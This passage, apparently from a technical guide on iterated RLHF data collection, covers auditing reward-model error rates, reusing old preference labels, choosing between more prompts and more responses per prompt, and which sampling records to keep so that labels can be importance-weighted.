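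For long outputs, a few extreme weights can dominate this average, so a direct check is safer. Developers can have people label 200 random outputs of the new policy and compare the reward model's error rate with that of the previous round. If the previous rate was 20%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, small enough to notice a rise to 30%. If the error rate rises that much, developers should collect more on-policy labels. If it is steady but raters reject many best-of-n picks, developers should give best-of-n a larger share of the next batch. Based on the training experiments described earlier, a weak policy may need other models' outputs at first and more of its own as it improves.

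Old labels are still worth keeping. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four rounds with a small policy, using a larger reward model in place of human raters, and collected preferences on 1,000 prompts each round. Training a reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. This was partly because it used more data, but the old labels cost nothing extra. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This suggests moving some labels from training to detection in later rounds, although the experiment didn't test that.

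Restarting each round of training from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, even with a new reward model. Developers who want to continue from the latest policy should first check it for overoptimization and keep an earlier checkpoint as a backup.

More frequent updates aren't always better. Ackermann and colleagues got clearly better results when they did more reinforcement learning between retrainings of the reward model. They suspect that the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards during training, was inaccurate after each reset. Their retraining used no new labels, so the result is a warning about the training method, not about frequent labeling.

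### More prompts or more responses

A batch of 2,000 labels can cover 2,000 prompts once or 500 prompts four times. For estimation, Tang and colleagues' bound favors more prompts. With n prompts and K responses to each, the sampling error is proportional to

√(1/n) + √(1/(nK))

If nK is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest at K = 1. For example, suppose the audit is meant to catch a failure that occurs on only one prompt in 1,000 but always occurs there. A sample of 2,000 different prompts has a 14% chance of missing it, while a sample of 500 prompts with four responses each has a 61% chance. If the 500 prompts show no failures, they therefore support an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, not the 0.15% that 2,000 different prompts would support.

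Collecting extra responses per prompt becomes worthwhile when adding a prompt takes much more time or computation than adding a response. If it takes c times as much, the bound is smallest at K = c^(2/3) responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues derived this for computation, with a reward model scoring the responses, but the arithmetic also applies to reading time. If raters need eight minutes to read a document and one minute to judge each summary, the formula gives four summaries per document. A refined version multiplies c by the ratio of the variance within prompts to the variance between them and takes the square root of the product. If the two variances are equal, it gives about three summaries.

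Experiments disagree on whether it is better to train on more prompts or on more labels per prompt. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a study of search engines, held the number of labels fixed and compared one label for every query with two, three or four labels for proportionally fewer queries. Covering more queries gave better top results. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer prompts with more responses worked better for preference training. One possible reason is that raters can compare each added response with all the others to the same prompt, whereas a search label involves no such comparison. A reasonable compromise is to use one response per prompt in the audit and pilot, and several in the training batches if the prompts are long.

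### What to record

Developers can reweight labels later only if they saved the right information when they collected them.

| Record | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt, its source and its probability of selection | Correcting for unusual prompts |
| Sampler and the shares in force at the time | Computing the mixture q |
| Log-probability under every model used as a sampler | Computing each importance weight |
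| Checkpoint, temperature and any cutoff for unlikely tokens | Recomputing probabilities |
| For best-of-n: n, the reward model version and all n scores | Estimating the output's rank |
| For selected pairs: the candidates and the selection rule | Simulating the selection |
| Rater, order of display, time taken and any repeat labels | Measuring rater error and cost |
| Whether the output belongs to the audit | Keeping it out of training |

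Because q includes all the samplers, computing it requires each output's probability under every sampler, including those that didn't generate it. In the example, three language models (the two successive policies and the optimism-bonus policy) generated the 7,400 outputs outside the audit. Scoring every output under each model takes 22,200 passes and no labels. Developers also have to save the reward models to calculate how likely each best-of-n sampler was to keep an output. With complete records, all 7,400 labels form one mixture, and no weight for the second policy exceeds 7,400/1,140, or about 6.5.

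Token cutoffs are easy to overlook. If a sampler chooses only among the five most likely tokens, it can never produce many of the outputs that the full model can, and the full model's log-probabilities are wrong for the outputs it does produce. If developers delete a checkpoint before scoring later outputs under it, they can still train on its labeled outputs and check them for failures, but they can no longer weight the combined sample correctly.
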